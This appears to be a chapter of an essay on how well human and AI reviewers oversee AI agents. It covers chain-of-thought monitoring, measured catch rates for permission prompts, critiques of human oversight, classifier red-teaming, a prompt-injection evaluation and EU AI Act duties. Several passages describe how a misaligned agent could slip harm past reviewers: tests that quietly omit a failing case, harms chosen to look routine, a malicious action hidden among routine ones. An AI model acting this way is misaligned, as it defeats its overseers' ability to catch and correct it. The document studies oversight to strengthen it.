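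The 3SUM session shows how hard it can be to review a model's research. Its sixteen million tokens are roughly 12 million words, which would take a person 800 hours, or twenty working weeks, to read at 250 words a minute. The employee didn't have to read them, because experts could study the finished algorithm and Lean could check it. If the session had produced a new way to train Claude, Anthropic's staff would have had to test the method and might also have wanted to know how the model arrived at it.

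One source of such information is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers or acts. A second AI can read far more of this text than a person can and report anything suspicious. This lets the staff see some of the work, if the model writes down the reasoning that matters and the second AI recognizes a problem.

Neither condition is certain to hold as models improve. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how today's oversight could get worse. It covers tests before release, monitoring during use and investigations after something goes wrong.

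A mathematician can ignore doubts about a model's written reasoning as long as Lean, a proof checker, accepts the result. Staff at an AI laboratory have no equivalent tool to confirm that a new training method does what they intended, so they need to find out early if they can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a way to do this. It treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, one of which is that the monitor catches harm, and assigns each an indicator. Every kind of failure described in the research it reviews breaks at least one of the five. If several indicators worsen at once, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. Even without knowing the cause, a laboratory's staff would know to rely less on what the model writes, and could give the model less freedom until they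 had another way to check its work.

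## How much a human approval tells us about an AI's safety

A company that has no proof checker for its agents' work often relies on a person's approval. That approval is evidence of safety only if the person would probably have refused something dangerous. Once someone has measured how often the reviewer catches dangerous work, they can use simple arithmetic to calculate how strong the evidence is.

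Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and the reviewer never refuses a safe one. The catch rates below come from the experiment in which Anthropic planted dangerous commands among permission prompts:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous actions approved | Share of approved actions that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 100 | 1% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 95 | 0.95% |
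| All testers | 13.6% | 86 | 0.87% |
| Classifier | 89% | 11 | 0.11% |

If d is the share of proposed actions that are dangerous and c is the catch rate, the last column is:

*d × (1 − c) / (1 − d × c)*

Before review, 1 action in 100 is dangerous. Among the actions a typical tester approves, about 1 in 116 is dangerous, rising to 1 in 105 after a long session. The classifier lowers the rate to 1 in 900. Someone who approves everything without looking is still right 99 percent of the time, which may be why bad reviewing is so easy to overlook.

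The assumption about safe actions can make the reviewer's approvals look more informative than they are. A person who refused 13.6 percent of all actions at random would catch the same share of dangerous actions as the testers did, but 1 percent of the approved actions would still be dangerous. To know how much an approval tells us, we therefore also need to know how often the reviewer refuses safe actions, and Anthropic does not give that figure for its testers.

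A long record without refusals is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose the agent slips only five dangerous actions into the 10,000, and the reviewer's chance of missing each one doesn't depend on the others. A reviewer with a 5 percent catch rate has a 77 percent chance of missing all five. With a 13.6 percent catch rate, the chance is still 48 percent.

### Adding a person to the classifier

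In the experiment, adding a person as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because the testers refused six that the classifier missed. At that rate, if 1 action in 100 were dangerous, a person would have to review more than 17,000 actions to stop one that the classifier had let through.

The main reason is the testers' low catch rate. Even if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the two together would have caught only 90.5 percent. The mistakes also overlapped, probably because some commands looked harmless to both. Testers refused 14.6 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5.2 percent of those it missed, a gap unlikely to be chance.

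Overlap between what the reviewer and the classifier catch reduces safety more when the reviewer is good. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 of the 100 dangerous actions in the example. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, only about two get past both. If all 80 are among the 89 that the classifier blocks anyway, 11 still get through. A reviewer who caught only those 11 would be much worse alone, but with the classifier would stop all 100.

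A second check is therefore most useful when it draws on different information. The user who asked Claude to "clean up old branches" knew something the classifier could not have learned from the command. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) makes the same point by distinguishing two reasons reviewers may miss a mistake. They may be fallible, or they may lack the understanding to recognize that kind of mistake, and more review helps only with fallibility.

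### Harmful work that looks correct

Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about misalignment. A misaligned agent might do harm through work that looks good. For example, an agent asked to write tests for a payment system could leave out the one case that its own code gets wrong. The reviewer would see only sensible tests and have no reason to refuse them. People who miss five out of six obvious dangers are unlikely to do better with hidden ones.

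A catch rate is also an average over the dangers the experimenters chose. An agent trying to get harmful work approved could choose the kinds that reviewers usually let through. If the harmful work looked exactly like good work, reviewers would refuse both equally often, and their approvals would be as uninformative as those of someone who refused at random.

Even if reviewers caught every error, as a proof checker does, their approval would show only that the work they approved was correct, not what the agent would do on a different task or with nobody checking.

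Approval is still useful. It gives people a chance to refuse, and they may well do so when they understand the request, as Yan's participants often did. It can leave a record that helps investigators if the record shows who decided, which Bashi AI's did not. It also identifies someone who answers for harm, as responsible charge does in engineering. A person who expects to answer for an action has reason to examine it carefully, but can do little about what they see if they lack the knowledge or power to intervene.

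### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that an operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure protects the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The accident began with a clogged filter that had caused trouble for weeks. Managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. A relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects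 to explanations that stop there.

Operators don't always become scapegoats. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, for which a court has since blamed the airline and the manufacturer. The engineers who lost their licenses over the Hyatt walkway collapse could have prevented it, so they were not scapegoats. Whether blame is fair depends on whether the person had real control, which a signature alone doesn't show.

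### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) makes the most thorough argument against using human oversight as a safeguard. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about algorithms such as those that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

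Green first objects that people can't do what these policies call for. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody click a button. Giving people discretion often makes decisions worse. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Policies on meaningful oversight usually call for reviewers to understand the algorithm, but in several experiments explanations made people trust an algorithm's wrong answers more.

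The second objection is that the promise of human oversight makes bad systems acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a decision has no purpose. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed sloppy investigators.

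Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then have to review and approve the justification.

Much of this evidence concerns predictions, which are unusually hard to check. A judge can't find out in the courtroom whether a defendant will commit another crime, but a developer can open a file before letting an agent run it. Green also mentions an exception, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors. So the findings may not apply to every use of agents. Still, Anthropic's testers did badly on commands that were supposed to be obvious.

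Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, which policies tend to conflate. They use "control" for measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent a failure, and "oversight" for work done after the event or at the level of policy to find failures, correct them and give people reasons to avoid the next one. A permission prompt is a form of control, while reading an agent's logs the next morning is oversight. A bank can rely on oversight for some fraud because it can reverse a payment, but nobody can restore a customer database that an agent has deleted if there was no backup.

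A company that advertises human oversight could mean that someone can stop an AI's action, such as a deletion, or only that someone will read about it afterward, so a customer should ask which. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can usefully oversee a language model's changes to a complex program as it makes them, because even the program's developers often don't know what a change will affect. They have more confidence in tests and formal proofs.

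The usual reply is that bad oversight is a reason to improve oversight. Neither Manheim and Homewood nor Green rules this out. Manheim and Homewood think a person in the loop can provide effective control if the company designs the whole system for it and can explain how that person would notice a particular danger in time. Green says it is an open question whether better design would help, and cites experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's. The Swedish breast-screening trial, which had good results, used a similar rule for when people saw the AI's marks.

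The reply is fair, but it doesn't justify relying on approvals whose quality nobody has tested. Green's doubts about training are relevant because studies have found that automation bias persists even when people have been trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output.

### What could make approvals worth more?

Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of how well people supervise a system:

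*coverage × detection × remediation*

Coverage is the share of failures that fall within the review, detection is the share of those that the reviewer notices, and remediation is the share of noticed failures that somebody prevents or repairs. Suppose a quarter of an agent's dangerous actions happen in sessions with permission checks switched off, as a quarter of Claude Code sessions were at the start. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of the rest stops about 10 percent of all the dangerous actions. Remediation can also fail after a reviewer notices a problem, as it did when a conditional approval at Bashi AI let a known error into the product.

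Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions should help with detection if each decision is easier to judge, as plans probably are. Merely reducing the number of prompts did not help the participants in Yan's experiment.

A company could also limit how much each person reviews. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled a reviewer who is perfect at first and gets tired after a certain number of reviews. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 reviews and then gets 2 percentage points worse with each one, down to a minimum of 20 percent. By the 40th review, the catch rate is 70 percent. Turan applied this to 125 actions, most of them risky, and varied how many a guard program sent to the reviewer:

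| Reviews before fatigue | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, more human review makes the system less safe past some point. An attacker can also exploit heavy review by hiding one malicious action among 50 routine ones, which succeeds 40 percent of the time if the guard sends nearly everything to the reviewer.

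Turan says these results follow from the assumed fatigue, not from observing people. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but even at the start they caught only about 17 percent of dangerous actions. If a limit on reviews kept them at 17 percent all day, 83 of the 100 dangerous actions would still pass. Limiting workload makes sense for reviewers who are good when fresh, but it can't make good reviewers out of people who never understood the requests.

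Using separate reviewers has a similar weakness. Two people who each catch 13.6 percent of dangers would together catch about 25 percent if their mistakes were unrelated. They would catch less if both saw the same uninformative command, or if the second relied on the first. The Hyatt walkways collapsed despite three separate stamps of approval. Separate reviewers help more when the problem is a conflict of interest, because someone who gains nothing from an approval finds it easier to refuse.

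**Planted errors** are the only remedy here that shows how reliable an approval is, though they don't directly improve reviewers. An employer has to remove any that reviewers miss, and should count the sound changes reviewers reject as well as the errors they catch. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 64 percent. That range would still be narrow enough to distinguish them from Anthropic's testers.

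The result holds only for the kind of error that the employer planted, and people don't always agree on what is dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the roles of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Human reviewers may agree more or less than these simulated ones, but an employer will probably plant errors that nobody disputes, so the catch rate for doubtful cases will remain unknown. To test for subtler harm, the employer could plant changes that pass every automatic test but do something the user would not want.

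### Letting AI do the reviewing

AI reviewers already catch far more of the obvious dangers than human reviewers do, and their developers can correct them for all users at once. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks trying to get harmful actions past Anthropic's classifier by inserting them into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The old version missed 12 percent of these attacks and the new version missed 7 percent. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, but missed about 2 percent of those that the old one caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

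Every user gets such a correction at once, much as FORTRAN's users did when IBM fixed the compiler. But every user is also exposed to any weaknesses that remain, and an agent built on a similar model might have the same ones.

Tests of AI reviewers can also be hard to interpret because the agent under review may resist most attacks by itself. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in the material that an agent reads, to make it leak data or commit fraud. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off and no extra safeguards, so we can learn little from the perfect score about how much the added checks help.

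If AI does the reviewing, someone still has to check whether it reviews well. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to verify this oversight. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, adds that some methods of oversight depend on features of current models that may not last. Readable reasoning is probably one such feature. AI reviewers, like human ones, therefore need repeated tests with planted errors, and a good result for one model may not hold for its successor.

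### What European law will require

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that its AI Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
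- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The organization that uses the system also has a duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

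Together these articles cover knowledge, sight and power fairly well. But like North Carolina's rule for engineers, they don't explicitly require enough time for each decision. They also don't require anyone to measure a catch rate. The duty concerning automation bias is especially modest, since people who know about a bias can still have it.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification could catch many careless mistakes, though two people comparing the same blurred photographs may well make the same mistake.

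The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under certain EU safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Ordinary software development is not on the list of sensitive uses, so the rules will not cover most developers who approve a coding agent's commands.
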